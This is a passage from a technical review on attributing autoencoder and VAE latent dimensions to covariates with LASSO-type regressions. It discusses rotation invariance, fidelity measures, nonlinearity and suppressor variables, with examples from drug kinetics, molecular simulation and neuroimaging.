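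The noise does the least harm when the effects of the latent dimensions on the output are perpendicular. In the example, a small further rotation makes them perpendicular and lowers the minimum to 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version of this result for nonlinear decoders. The favoured axes resemble those of PCA.

The preferred axes needn't resemble the covariates, because they depend on how strongly each direction in the latent space changes the output. In the tacrolimus simulation, for example, the direction that changes the concentration curve most could easily be a mixture of clearance and volume. The preference disappears when two dimensions change the output equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, since every rotation of them then gives the same loss.

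Rolínek and colleagues scored how well single latents matched the factors that generated the images in dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, from 0 to 1. A β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β, averaged 0.33. The average fell to 0.12 when the encoder could produce correlated noise, and a plain autoencoder scored 0.09. The diagonal posterior, which keeps the noise uncorrelated, helps, but 0.33 is far from one factor per latent.

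### Agreement between training runs

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. They scored how well each model separated the known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. Measures that don't need the true factors, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs.

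They also found that most of the methods made random draws of z uncorrelated across dimensions but often left the means μ correlated, which is a problem for analysts who regress the means.

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the DCI score, which presupposes meaningful axes, also varied widely between seeds, from 0.157 to 0.471 for the same β-VAE on dSprites. The score varied little for standard VAEs and some other variants. But two runs can have the same score and different axes, so stable scores don't show that the runs learned the same latents.

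Wisinski, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder*, retrained a β-VAE 50 times and compared its latents across runs. The model compresses monthly maps of ocean temperature, ocean heat and outgoing radiation into 20 latents. Its reconstruction error varied by only about 1% between runs. They paired each latent in a reference run with one in each new run, choosing the pairs with the highest total absolute correlation. The average correlation for each latent ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, and the overall average was about 0.5.

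This agreement is even weaker than it seems, because randomly rotating 20 uncorrelated latents of equal variance and pairing them in the same way would give an average correlation of a little over 0.4. The least reproducible latents are close to that level. The two most reproducible latents are strongly associated with El Niño, the dominant pattern in the region. The difference in loss between two rotations is proportional to β, which Wisinski and colleagues set to 0.0005, so a weak preference for particular axes may explain part of the disagreement.

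Chance agreement is much higher with fewer latents. *One latent to fit them all* (2025), for example, uses a VAE with only two latents to describe how stars and black holes change the distribution of matter in simulated universes. Randomly rotating two uncorrelated latents with equal variance would give latents whose correlation with the originals, after matching, averages 0.90 and is never below 0.71. So a correlation of 0.9 between training runs of a two-latent network would not show that the runs had settled on the same axes.

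The space that the latents span is often more reproducible than the axes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that all the best linear autoencoders for a dataset share one subspace, while the training procedure determines the axes within it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that across 96 training runs of sparse autoencoders, features that rarely reappeared individually still spanned nearly the same subspaces.

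Some of the disagreement may be reversible. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that, for several common model types, representations from different runs nearly match after a rigid transformation such as a rotation. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, can then recover the axes up to their order and signs. However, ICA needs non-Gaussian latents, and a VAE's prior pulls its latents towards a Gaussian.

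### One regression for all the latents

If the space is reproducible and the axes are not, an analyst can ask which covariates account for the latent representation as a whole. Put the latents in a table Z with n rows and K columns, the covariates in a table X with n rows and p columns, and the coefficients in a table B with p rows and K columns. Row bⱼ holds the K coefficients of covariate j. The joint regression minimises

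(1/2n) ‖Z − XB‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖bⱼ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is a group LASSO with one group for each covariate, and is also known as the multi-task LASSO. The penalty on a row has a corner only where all K coefficients are zero, so the regression keeps or drops a covariate for all the latents at once.

The selected set is the same after any rotation. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of the axes, so that the new latents are ZQ. For any coefficients B, try BQ as the coefficients for the new latents. The residuals are

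ZQ − XBQ = (Z − XB)Q.

Multiplying by Q doesn't change the length of any row, so the squared error is the same. Row j of BQ is bⱼQ, which has the same length as bⱼ, so the penalty is the same too. B for the old latents and BQ for the new latents therefore give the same value of the objective. Because Q is invertible, B is a minimiser for the old latents exactly when BQ is one for the new latents. Since bⱼQ is zero only if bⱼ is zero, both regressions select the same covariates at every λ. If the cases are split the same way, the cross-validation errors are also unchanged, so cross-validation picks the same λ.

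The two encoders from the start of this section show the difference at λ = 0.1:

| Latent | x₁, separate | x₂, separate | x₁, joint | x₂, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| z₁′ | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| z₂′ | −0.61 | 0.61 | −0.64 | 0.64 |

In the joint regression, each covariate's coefficient vector has length 0.9 for both encoders. At λ = 0.8 the length falls to 0.2, so the joint regression keeps both covariates, whereas separate regressions would drop them for the second encoder.

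The joint regression gives each covariate a direction in the latent space, though it can't assign the covariate to a particular dimension. Rotating the latent space also leaves the angles between these directions unchanged. In the tacrolimus simulation, genotype, age, albumin and haemoglobin act only through clearance. If the latents are roughly linear in log clearance and log volume, the coefficients of all four should lie along one line, with age and haemoglobin pointing the opposite way from the other two. An analyst could learn from this that the covariates share a single pathway, even if no latent dimension corresponds to clearance.

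Fitting all the latents jointly also makes it harder to detect a covariate related to only one of them. An irrelevant covariate has a chance covariance with every latent, and with 20 uncorrelated latents the vector of these covariances has a length of about 4.4 times the typical chance covariance with one latent. A covariate whose true covariance with a single latent is four times that typical value would stand out clearly in a regression for that latent. In the joint regression, its covariance vector would have a length of about 5.9 times the typical value, which is much closer to the 4.4 of an irrelevant covariate.

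### Stretching and bending

The proof requires the mapping between the two sets of latents to preserve lengths. If an encoder shrinks z₁ to a tenth of its size and the decoder multiplies it by ten, x₁ drops out of the joint regression at λ = 0.1, while x₂ stays in until λ = 1. A plain autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't prevent this rescaling, and a VAE's prior only discourages it.

Whitening the latents, which makes them uncorrelated with variance one, removes the problem. As Łazęcka and Szczurek note, this determines the latents only up to a rotation. If two encoders' latents differ by an invertible linear mapping, their whitened versions differ by a rotation or reflection, so the joint regression selects the same covariates for both. However, whitening also scales up dimensions that the VAE hardly uses until they count as much as the others, so the analyst should remove those first.

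Whitening doesn't help with nonlinear mappings. For example, rotating each case of the earlier pair (x₁, x₂) by an angle, in radians, equal to its squared distance from the origin twists the latent space into a spiral. The latents keep the same isotropic Gaussian distribution, and a decoder can undo the twist because each case's distance from the origin hasn't changed. But the length of each covariate's vector of covariances with the latents falls from 1 to 0.2. At λ = 0.3, the joint regression therefore selects nothing, although the two latents still determine both covariates exactly. A trained network is unlikely to learn such a spiral, but a milder curve would also weaken the linear relationships, and two training runs may curve the space differently.

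### More factors than dimensions

A latent representation can encode more factors than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. No rotation can then give each factor its own dimension. If two latents represent three independent factors, for example, at least one latent must mix two or more of them.

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, studied mixed latents using simulated cells, for which the true factors were known. In the simulation, hidden variables represent core gene programs. Batch effects and cell type then modify these programs in stages, and the final state produces the gene counts. Schuster trained autoencoders on the counts and used linear regression to measure how well all the latents together could recover each hidden variable. The recovered factors were linear combinations of latent dimensions rather than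 single dimensions.

Recovery was best for the final hidden state, which produces the counts directly, followed by cell type, batch effects, and lastly the original programs. Larger networks tended to recover the more distant variables less well, even though their validation loss was lower. A joint regression would deal with the mixing, but it could still drop a covariate that measures an original program, because the latents contain less linear information about that program.

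Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for separating mixed factors. When Schuster applied them to the latents, single features matched the observed counts and the final hidden state almost perfectly, but none matched an original program. The autoencoders recovered the variables no better than PCA or ICA.

### Latents with a fixed meaning

Another approach is to give each latent a meaning from the start, for example by rotating or otherwise transforming the latents until each lines up with a covariate. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that this involves a trade-off when covariates are correlated. Suppose two covariates have a correlation of 0.6 and the latents determine both exactly. Two latents can then match the covariates perfectly, but only if they also have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. If the latents must be uncorrelated, their best average correlation with their covariates is 0.95.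 If each latent must be uncorrelated with the other's covariate, the best average is 0.8. Attribution after such a transformation is also partly circular, because the analyst has used the covariates to choose the axes.

Drug modelling offers a way to fix the axes without using the covariates. Rohleff, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Parameter Estimation and Covariate Selection via Variational Autoencoders*, replace the decoder network with the equations that pharmacologists use for drug concentrations. For the asthma drug theophylline, the encoder takes a patient's measured concentrations and returns three latents, the logarithms of the absorption rate kₐ, the elimination rate kₑ and the volume V. The decoder solves the equations with these values, so rotating the latents would produce a different curve, and training can't exchange one set of axes for another. The encoder can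 also produce correlated noise, because the axes no longer depend on a diagonal posterior.

The method selects covariates for these named latents during training. It uses an information criterion instead of the LASSO penalty, which avoids shrinkage. The criterion adds a penalty of ln N for each non-zero effect of a covariate on a latent, where N is the number of patients. As in the joint regression, a covariate drops out completely if its effects on all the latents are zero, but here a zero effect on a single latent is also meaningful.

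In data from 12 patients with two covariates, weight and sex, the VAE selected effects of weight on volume and on the absorption rate. Two established stepwise methods selected the same effects, while a third selected only the effect on volume. The models with and without the absorption effect differed by less than one point on the information criterion, so the data barely support that effect. Rohleff and colleagues report that runs with different seeds gave practically the same solution.

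Different methods can select different covariates even when the latents are named. An earlier conference abstract with the same title, by Rohleff, Bräm and colleagues, describes a model of newborns' weight with seven parameters and five covariates. The VAE and one stepwise method each selected 14 effects and another selected 13, but all three shared only seven.

The equations can also leave the parameters ambiguous. In the theophylline model, exchanging kₐ and kₑ and multiplying V by kₑ/kₐ gives exactly the same concentration curve. With the published averages, the volume would fall from 32 litres to about 1.7, which is less than the volume of blood plasma, so a pharmacologist can reject the second solution. Li, Prague and colleagues (2026), in *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models*, had a similar problem with a model of antibody levels after vaccination.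 They couldn't distinguish the decay rate of the antibodies from that of the cells that produce them using antibody measurements alone, so they required the antibodies to decay faster. They also restart the estimation from different initial values to check that it converges to the same answer.

Even the choice between equally meaningful parameters affects the attribution. Clearance is the elimination rate kₑ times the volume V, so its logarithm is the sum of two of the theophylline latents. In the published VAE model, weight affects volume, with a coefficient of 0.57, but not the elimination rate. Weight must then affect clearance with the same coefficient. A pharmacologist who used clearance and volume as the latents would need two weight effects instead of one, and the information criterion would penalize both.

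## How well a sparse linear model reproduces the encoder

A selected set can be correct and stable and still account for little of what the encoder computes. Fidelity is how closely the sparse linear model reproduces the encoder's output. The usual measure, which scikit-learn's *LassoCV* calls the score, is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²,

where ẑᵢ is the linear model's prediction for case i and z̄ is the average of z. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On held-out cases it can be negative.

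Fidelity is how closely one model reproduces another, not how accurately either describes the world. A researcher might hope that a latent dimension tracks drug clearance when the encoder has learned to track volume. A regression that reproduces this dimension with an R² of 0.99 has high fidelity but is useless as a guide to clearance. Similarly, the 99% accuracy of the chignolin classifiers is the share of state labels they got right, not a measure of how closely a linear model follows the network's output.

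A sparse linear model can closely match the encoder on held-out cases while relying on a covariate the encoder doesn't use. In the four-patient example, dose time equals the product of age group and gene variant for every patient. Suppose an encoder receives all three covariates and outputs that product. At λ = 0.1 the LASSO selects only dose time, with a coefficient of 0.9 and an R² of 0.99. R² stays at 0.99 for new patients as long as the clinic schedules doses the same way. Moving one patient's dose from morning to evening exposes the mistake, because the linear prediction falls by 1.8 while the encoder's output doesn't change.

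### Two latents that the LASSO misses

Suppose z = x₁², where x₁ has a symmetric distribution with mean zero. The covariance of x₁ with z is the average of x₁³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. With unlimited data, the LASSO therefore gives x₁ a coefficient of zero at every λ, although x₁ determines z completely.

In a finite sample the covariance is not exactly zero. If x₁ is normal, its chance covariance with z is typically about 2.2 times that of an irrelevant covariate, so the LASSO may select x₁ first. But the sign of its coefficient is then random, and R² is still close to zero.

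The cancellation requires x₁ to be spread evenly around the turning point of the curve. Age squared has its turning point at zero, and all patients' ages lie above it. For ages with the mean and standard deviation from the tacrolimus simulation, a straight line explains 96% of the variance in age squared.

The second case is z = x₁x₂, where the two covariates are independent and have mean zero. The covariance of x₁ with z is the average of x₁² times the average of x₂, which is zero. The same holds for x₂, so the LASSO drops both. If x₂ has a mean of 1 instead, and both variances are one, x₁ gets a least-squares coefficient of 1 and R² rises to 0.5. But x₂ still gets a coefficient of zero, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that z depends on x₁ alone.

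In the pure cases, an R² near zero at least shows the analyst that something is missing. The omission is easier to overlook when part of the encoder is linear. If z = 2x₁ + x₂x₃, with independent covariates of mean zero and variance one, the LASSO selects only x₁ and R² is about 0.8 at a low λ. Many analysts would be satisfied with that figure, even though the selected set omits two of the three covariates that determine z.

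### One latent variable, several lists

The tutorial *Sparse linear models* shows how much a sparse linear model's fit to the encoder can vary for a single latent dimension. It is written for mlcolvar, a Python library that trains collective variables. The data come from an aldol reaction that Bonati, Rizzi and Parrinello simulated in *Data-Driven Collective Variables for Enhanced Sampling* (2020). In this reaction, vinyl alcohol and formaldehyde join through a new carbon–carbon bond while a proton moves from one oxygen to the other. The tutorial uses 5,001 snapshots of the reactants and 5,001 of the products, each described by 40 contacts, one for each pair of atoms excluding hydrogen–hydrogen pairs. A contact falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the two atoms move apart.

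An autoencoder compresses the 40 contacts into one latent dimension, z. The LASSO regresses z on the same 40 contacts, scaled to variance one. Because these contacts are the encoder's complete input, z is an exact function of them, and any variation in z that the regression doesn't explain must come from nonlinearity or from the penalty.

With λ chosen by cross-validation, the LASSO keeps 25 contacts and has an R² of 0.9986. At λ = 0.5, it keeps five and has an R² of 0.959. The tutorial also gives the coefficients at several values of λ, including those of the oxygen–hydrogen contacts oh2.9 and oh2.3 and the carbon–carbon contact cc2.1.

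| λ | Contacts kept | oh2.9 | oh2.3 | cc2.1 | Share of variance in z reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 1 | −0.177 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| 2.28 | 2 | −0.322 | 0.020 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 3 | −0.985 | 0.680 | −0.003 | 85% |
| 0.61 | 4 | −1.158 | 0.812 | −0.074 | 94% |
| 0.53 | 5 | −1.183 | 0.857 | −0.044 | 96% |
| 0.11 | 8 | −0.953 | 0.862 | 0 | over 99% |
| 0.0026 | 25 | −0.860 | 0.786 | 0 | 99.9% |

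The tutorial does not print the shares for the first six rows, so those shares are estimates from the coefficients it does print. With one standardised covariate, for example, the share is (c² − λ²)/Var(z), where c is the covariate's covariance with z. The coefficients imply that c is 2.625 for oh2.9 and that Var(z) is about 7.05, which gives a share of 13% at λ = 2.45.

Shrinkage accounts for almost all of that 13%. Least squares on oh2.9 alone would reproduce c²/Var(z), or about 98%, which is more than the five-contact LASSO model reproduces at λ = 0.5. Least squares on oh2.9 and oh2.3 together would reproduce over 99%. The drop from 99.9% to 95.9% between the 25-contact and five-contact models is therefore a poor measure of what the 20 contacts that the LASSO removed contribute. To measure that, an analyst first has to refit the five remaining contacts without a penalty.

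The coefficients also depend on λ. The coefficient of oh2.9 grows in magnitude from −0.18 to −1.18 as other contacts enter, then shrinks to −0.86. The contact cc2.1 appears in the models with three, four and five contacts but not in those with eight and 25, where the penalty is lower, because the contacts that entered later made it redundant.

Even the number 25 depends on a software setting. λmax is 2.625, so the chosen value of 0.0026 is the lowest on scikit-learn's default grid, and a grid extending to lower values might have given a longer list. The mlcolvar source code computes R² on the snapshots used for the fit, not on held-out ones.

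The tutorial also labels each snapshot by the sign of z and trains a LASSO classifier to predict the label. The classifier reaches 100% accuracy with cc2.1 alone. When allowed more contacts, it adds oh2.3 and then co2.5, a carbon–oxygen contact. It never selects oh2.9, which has the largest coefficient in every regression.

The regression first selects the contact with the largest covariance with z, while the classifier first selects the one with the largest covariance with the label, coded +1 or −1. The classifier therefore favors contacts that are almost constant within each state but differ between states. In the regression, a contact has an advantage if it also follows the variation of z within a state. The classifier's rule for choosing λ, also used in the chignolin study, penalizes each selected contact, whereas the regression's rule depends only on prediction error.

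(The printed accuracy falls to 99.80% with two contacts and 99.40% with three, which is probably an artefact. The code works out accuracy from the average score over five folds, assuming that each fold keeps as many contacts as the final model. One fold with one contact too many would lower the printed accuracy by exactly 0.2 points, even if the classifier made no errors.)

The single contact cc2.1 is enough to tell apart the two states that z separates. The five contacts give a short approximate formula for z, and the 25 contacts give a better linear prediction of z for similar snapshots. None of these three lists is the set of contacts that the encoder uses.

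Bonati and colleagues had trained a different network on this reaction and ranked the contacts by the size of their first-layer weights. Three contacts had much larger weights than the rest: the one for the new carbon–carbon bond and two oxygen–hydrogen contacts that follow the proton. The first three contacts on the LASSO path are of the same kinds, although the tutorial doesn't identify which atoms its labels refer to.

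### High fidelity in two states

The aldol data contain reactants and products but no configurations between them, so R² can be high even if the linear model has the wrong shape. A collective variable has to work for those configurations too.

Suppose a single contact x is close to −1 in one state and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each state, and the encoder computes z = x³. The best straight line has a slope of 1.05 and an R² of 0.96, but most of that R² comes from the gap between the states, which almost any increasing function of x would reproduce. Within either state, the encoder's slope is about 3, and the line reproduces only 56% of the variance in z. Between the states, at x = 0.5, the line gives 0.52 and the encoder gives 0.125.

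In patient data, if a latent dimension mainly separates two clinical groups, a regression can reach a high R² by identifying the group and still explain little of the variation between patients in the same group.

### Why the tacrolimus curves could not be recovered

Perazzolo and colleagues tested indirectly how well their LASSO reproduces the encoder. They predicted each patient's latent values from the covariates, ran the predictions through the VAE's decoder, and compared the resulting concentration curves with the real ones. They report "insufficient accuracy" without giving a figure, and attribute it mainly to the LASSO's linearity. They still conclude that the method selects covariates effectively.

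Their explanation covers only one of two possible causes. Let L be the best linear prediction of z from the covariates x, and E[z | x] the best prediction of any form. The variance of z is then

Var(z) = Var(L) + Var(E[z | x] − L) + E[Var(z | x)].

The first term is the part a linear model can reproduce. The second is the part it misses because of nonlinearity, which a more flexible model could recover. The third is variation among patients with identical covariates, which no function of the covariates can predict.

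In the tacrolimus equations, the third term, which comes from the random effects, is by far the largest. If z follows the log elimination rate, the covariates explain only 16% of its variance, as calculated earlier, and the third term is the other 84%. The second term is under 0.5% because genotype has the largest effect, and a straight line through its codes 1, 2 and 3 captures 98% of the variance in their logarithm. The VAE's latents may be curved functions of the log elimination rate, which would make the second term larger but couldn't reduce the variation due to the random effects.

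The concentration curves lead to the same conclusion. Soon after the dose, the concentration is nearly proportional to 1/V, and no covariate affects the volume V, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.653. Even a prediction from the true equations and every covariate would have an average percentage error of at least about 49% at that point on the curve (2Φ(0.653) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). The VAE, which takes each patient's curve as input, had an average error of 2.26%. With an R² of 0.16, the predicted latents also have only 40% of the real latents' standard deviation, so the decoded curves all resemble a typical patient's.

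If random variation caused the failure to recover the curves, the failure is not evidence against the selected covariates, because a covariate can have a real but small effect on z that 10,000 patients may be enough to detect. If the cause were nonlinearity, as Perazzolo and colleagues believe, the selection would be less trustworthy, because nonlinearity can make the LASSO drop a covariate that matters. Their explanation for the failure therefore makes their conclusion harder to defend.

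They could have separated the two causes by fitting a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the same covariates and latents and comparing its R² on new patients with a linear model's. A much higher R² from the flexible model would have pointed to nonlinearity. In a simulation, they could also have set the random effects to zero, retrained, and decoded again.

### Adding squares and products

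The simplest way to fix the two hard cases is to add squares and products of the covariates to the list of candidates, as Trizio and colleagues suggest. With x₁² and x₁x₂ included, both latents are linear in the candidates, and the LASSO can select the right term for each.

Adding all squares and pairwise products to a list of p covariates contributes p squares and p(p − 1)/2 products, for a total of p(p + 3)/2 candidates. The nine tacrolimus covariates become 54 candidates, the 40 aldol contacts become 860, and the 927 hydrogen-bond contacts of BPTI become 431,055. If the candidates are irrelevant and uncorrelated and λ is three times the typical chance covariance, the LASSO would select on average about 0.1 candidates from 40 and 2.3 from 860. Reducing the average for 860 candidates to 0.1 would require raising λ to about 3.8 times the typical chance covariance, which would also remove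 weaker real effects.

Squares can also be highly correlated with the original covariates. The correlation between age and age squared is 0.98 in the tacrolimus simulation, so the LASSO could easily select age in one sample and age squared in another. Subtracting the mean before squaring reduces the correlation to zero for a symmetrically distributed covariate, but it also changes the meaning of the terms. The product (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) equals x₁x₂ − bx₁ − ax₂ + ab, so a latent that takes one term to express with centred covariates may take three with uncentred ones. An analyst who counts selected terms should therefore report how the covariates were centred.

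Second-order terms often help even when the encoder isn't exactly quadratic. For normal x₁, the square reproduces 88% of the variance in |x₁|. But these terms don't help with z = x₁x₂x₃ when the covariates are independent with mean zero, because z then has zero covariance with every covariate, square and pairwise product.

### Screening with gradients first

Another way to shorten the list is to use the network's gradients. The gradient of z with respect to an input is the rate at which z changes as that input changes. Trizio and colleagues average its absolute value over the dataset and multiply by the input's standard deviation. In an analysis of chignolin that they describe, this reduced 4,278 distances between atoms to about 200, which became the inputs of a new network.

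Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating committor landscape of biomolecules with a general pairwise interaction model*, combine such a screen with the LASSO. Their network estimates the committor, the probability that a molecule starting from a given configuration reaches one state before another. Here the two states are the folded and unfolded states of chignolin. The committor is almost flat near 0 and 1, so they apply the LASSO to z, the network's output before a sigmoid converts it to a probability. The network receives 40 backbone atoms, which have 780 distances between them. They worried that a LASSO on all the distances could give degenerate formulas, so they kept the 22 with the highest sensitivity scores near the transition, and the LASSO selected seven of those.

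| Distance between | Sensitivity (highest = 1) | LASSO coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Residues 1 and 10 (N and O) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Residues 3 and 7 (O and O) | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Residues 1 and 10 (O and O) | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Residues 1 and 9 (O and O) | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Residues 5 and 10 (O and O) | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Residues 3 and 8 (O and N) | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Residues 2 and 10 (N and C) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
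| Residues 1 and 8 (N and O) | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The two rankings barely agree. The LASSO dropped the distance with the highest sensitivity and gave the second highest its smallest non-zero coefficient. A likely reason is that many of the distances are correlated. Twelve of the 22 connect residue 1 or 2 to residue 9 or 10, at opposite ends of the chain, and should all shrink together as the ends meet, so the LASSO can replace one with another.

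Screening does not make the LASSO any better at handling nonlinearity. For z = x₁² with normal x₁, the average absolute gradient is 1.6, so x₁ easily passes the screen, and the LASSO then drops it. The combination is still useful as a diagnostic. A covariate with a large gradient and a zero coefficient either has a substitute in the model or affects z in a way that a straight line can't capture. (Whether a gradient shows what the network uses is a separate question.)

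Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested the network's accuracy on 18 configurations that it had not seen in training. They ran 60 short simulations from each and compared the proportion that folded first with the predicted committor. They tested the linear formula differently, by using it as the collective variable in simulations that pushed the protein along it so that folding and unfolding happened more often. The free-energy difference between the two states converged within 2 microseconds, slightly faster than in the earlier work whose protocol they followed.

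They report no R² between the formula and the network. The simulation result can't substitute for one because, as Trizio and colleagues note, the free-energy difference hardly depends on the collective variable as long as the variable distinguishes the two states. The seven distances are therefore a practical tool for simulating chignolin, but how closely they reproduce the committor, especially near the transition, is unknown.

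### Symbolic regression and local fits

Symbolic regression searches for a formula by building candidates from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, and balancing their error against their length. It could find x₁² or x₁x₂x₃ without the analyst listing those terms in advance. Trizio and colleagues see the LASSO as similar in spirit but easier to optimise, because it considers only weighted sums. Unlike a LASSO fit, a search through formulas isn't guaranteed to find the best one, and two runs may return different formulas with nearly the same error, so symbolic regression is most practical with a short list of covariates. A compromise is to add squares, products or logarithms of the covariates to a LASSO, so that the analyst chooses the terms and the LASSO fits their weights.

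A local fit applies the linear model to a limited range of cases. For z = x₁² with normal x₁, a regression on the cases with positive x₁ has a slope of 2.2 and an R² of 0.88. On the negative cases the slope is −2.2, so the two slopes cancel and the coefficient over all cases is zero. For z = x₁x₂, splitting the cases by the sign of x₂ reveals the effect of x₁ in the same way, with an R² of 0.64 in each half.

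The analyst has to choose the regions, though, and a split on x₃ would have revealed nothing in either example. LIME avoids this choice by fitting around one case at a time, but it gives a separate list of covariates for each case. In simulations with metastable states, the states are natural regions, and fitting each one separately would show whether the linear model captures more than the differences between states.

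### Fidelity figures to report

The basic measure is R² at the λ that produced the published list, calculated on cases that were not used to train either the encoder or the LASSO. For simulations, these cases should come from a separate run or a separate stretch of time, since neighbouring snapshots are too similar to test the fit independently. Each latent dimension needs its own R², because an average of 50% could mean that the covariates explain every dimension moderately well, or that they explain one completely and another not at all.

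Fitting the same covariates without the penalty and computing R² would show how much of the error is due to shrinkage. Yerxa and colleagues do something close to this in their study of visual cortex. They refit the selected units at ten model sizes and score the predictions over several train–test splits. This gives a curve of predictive accuracy against the number of units, which is more informative than a single model at one λ. They predict the activity of real neurons, but the same curve would work for a latent dimension.

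A third R², from a flexible model that uses all the covariates, estimates the most that any attribution to those covariates could explain. In the tacrolimus calculation at λ = 0.1, where the LASSO keeps only genotype, the three R² values would be about 8%, 14% and 16%. Shrinkage accounts for about 6 of the 8 percentage points between the LASSO and the best possible prediction, the other covariates add only about 2, and the remaining 84% of the variance in z can't be explained by these covariates.

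For encoder-input covariates, a study should also report the linear model's error on changed inputs. The changes have to be physically possible, which is difficult for molecules because moving one atom alters many distances, but swapping two identical atoms is easy. The networks in *Descriptors-free Collective Variables From Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) receive atomic coordinates directly and give the same output after such a swap. A linear model that uses the distance to one particular hydrogen atom generally changes its output when that atom is swapped with another hydrogen. If the two hydrogens never trade places in the simulation, R² on held-out snapshots will not reveal this difference, but exchanging their coordinates in a single snapshot will.

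## What it means for a covariate to drive a representation

Researchers who say that a covariate drives z may mean one of three things, and a linear model that reproduces z perfectly on held-out cases does not show which they mean. They may mean an association, that z and the covariate vary together across cases. They may mean that the encoder responds to the covariate, so that changing it in the input changes the output. Or they may be making a causal claim about the world, for example that a patient's genotype changes how fast the drug leaves the blood, and so changes the curve that the encoder receives.

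The LASSO uses only observed values of z and the covariates, so on its own it provides evidence of association.

| Claim | Encoder-input covariate | External covariate |
|---|---|---|
| z and the covariate vary together | The LASSO gives evidence | The LASSO gives evidence |
| Changing the covariate changes the encoder's output | The LASSO suggests it; changing the input tests it | False, because the encoder never receives the covariate |
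| Changing the covariate in the world changes the measured data | Needs an experiment or causal assumptions | Needs an experiment or causal assumptions |

The tacrolimus VAE's encoder therefore does not use age, however large the coefficient of age. The causal claim about genotype is true in that study because Perazzolo and colleagues put genotype into the clearance equation. In real patients, a LASSO could give genotype the same coefficient even if genotype had no effect of its own but was correlated with something that did.

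### Two encoders that agree on the data

Suppose a clinic weighs every patient on two scales, and the readings x₁ and x₂ are equal for every patient. One encoder returns x₁ and another returns x₂. Their outputs are identical for these patients, so fitting a LASSO to either encoder gives the same result. Telling the encoders apart requires an input that the data do not contain, such as one where only the first reading is raised by 1. The first encoder's output then rises by 1, while the second's stays the same.

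If the readings differ slightly, the LASSO can distinguish the encoders as long as both are exactly linear, because x₁ then fits the first encoder's output perfectly and x₂ doesn't. A small nonlinearity can make the LASSO select the wrong reading. Suppose the second scale reads a little low for heavy patients, and an encoder takes only the first reading but compresses high values by the same amount. Its output then equals x₂ for every patient, so the LASSO selects x₂ even though the encoder doesn't use it.

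### Suppressor variables

A covariate can have a large coefficient even when it has no association with z. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

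x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, z = s.

The best linear prediction of z is x₁ − x₂, so x₂ has a weight of −1. But if s and d are independent, x₂ is uncorrelated with z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from x₁.

If s and d have variance one and the covariates keep their original units, the LASSO selects only x₁ when λ is between 1/3 and 1. Below 1/3, the coefficients are 1 − 2λ for x₁ and −(1 − 3λ) for x₂. At λ = 0.1 they are 0.8 and −0.7, and R² is 0.95. A penalty above 1/3 excludes the suppressor x₂ but keeps R² below 0.5, the value for an unpenalised regression on x₁ alone.

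If an encoder receives both channels and subtracts x₂ from the other, the weight of −1 correctly describes the encoder's response, because increasing x₂ by 1 lowers z by 1. The weight is wrong as a statement of association, because cases with high x₂ do not tend to have low z.

The same thing can happen with external covariates. Haemoglobin is typically higher in men than in women. If z depended on how far a patient's haemoglobin was from the normal level for their sex, the regression would use sex to correct the haemoglobin value, so sex would have a non-zero coefficient even if men and women had the same average z.

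Haufe and colleagues show that neither sparsity nor stability solves the problem. In their simulated brain recordings, every set of classifier weights, including one with an L1 penalty, had large weights in a region with no task-related activity. These weights were highly stable across repetitions and would have passed a significance test. The L1-penalised weights had a correlation of only 0.65 with the true pattern of activity. Their remedy is to convert the weights into a pattern, which for a single output is

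aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ẑ) / Var(ẑ),

where ẑ is the linear model's output. In the two-channel example this gives (1, 0), and in the simulations the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the truth. An attribution study can do something similar by reporting each covariate's covariance with z next to its LASSO coefficient. A large coefficient with a covariance near zero indicates a suppressor. The covariance can't replace the coefficient, though, because it is also high for any covariate that merely correlates with a relevant one.

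*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how popular explanation methods treat a suppressor in a two-variable classification problem. Gradients, ablation, permutation importance, LIME and SHAP (a method that averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features) all gave the suppressor non-zero importance. The covariance pattern and a plot of the model's average output at each observed value of the feature gave it none. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that credit such variables "suppressor attributors".

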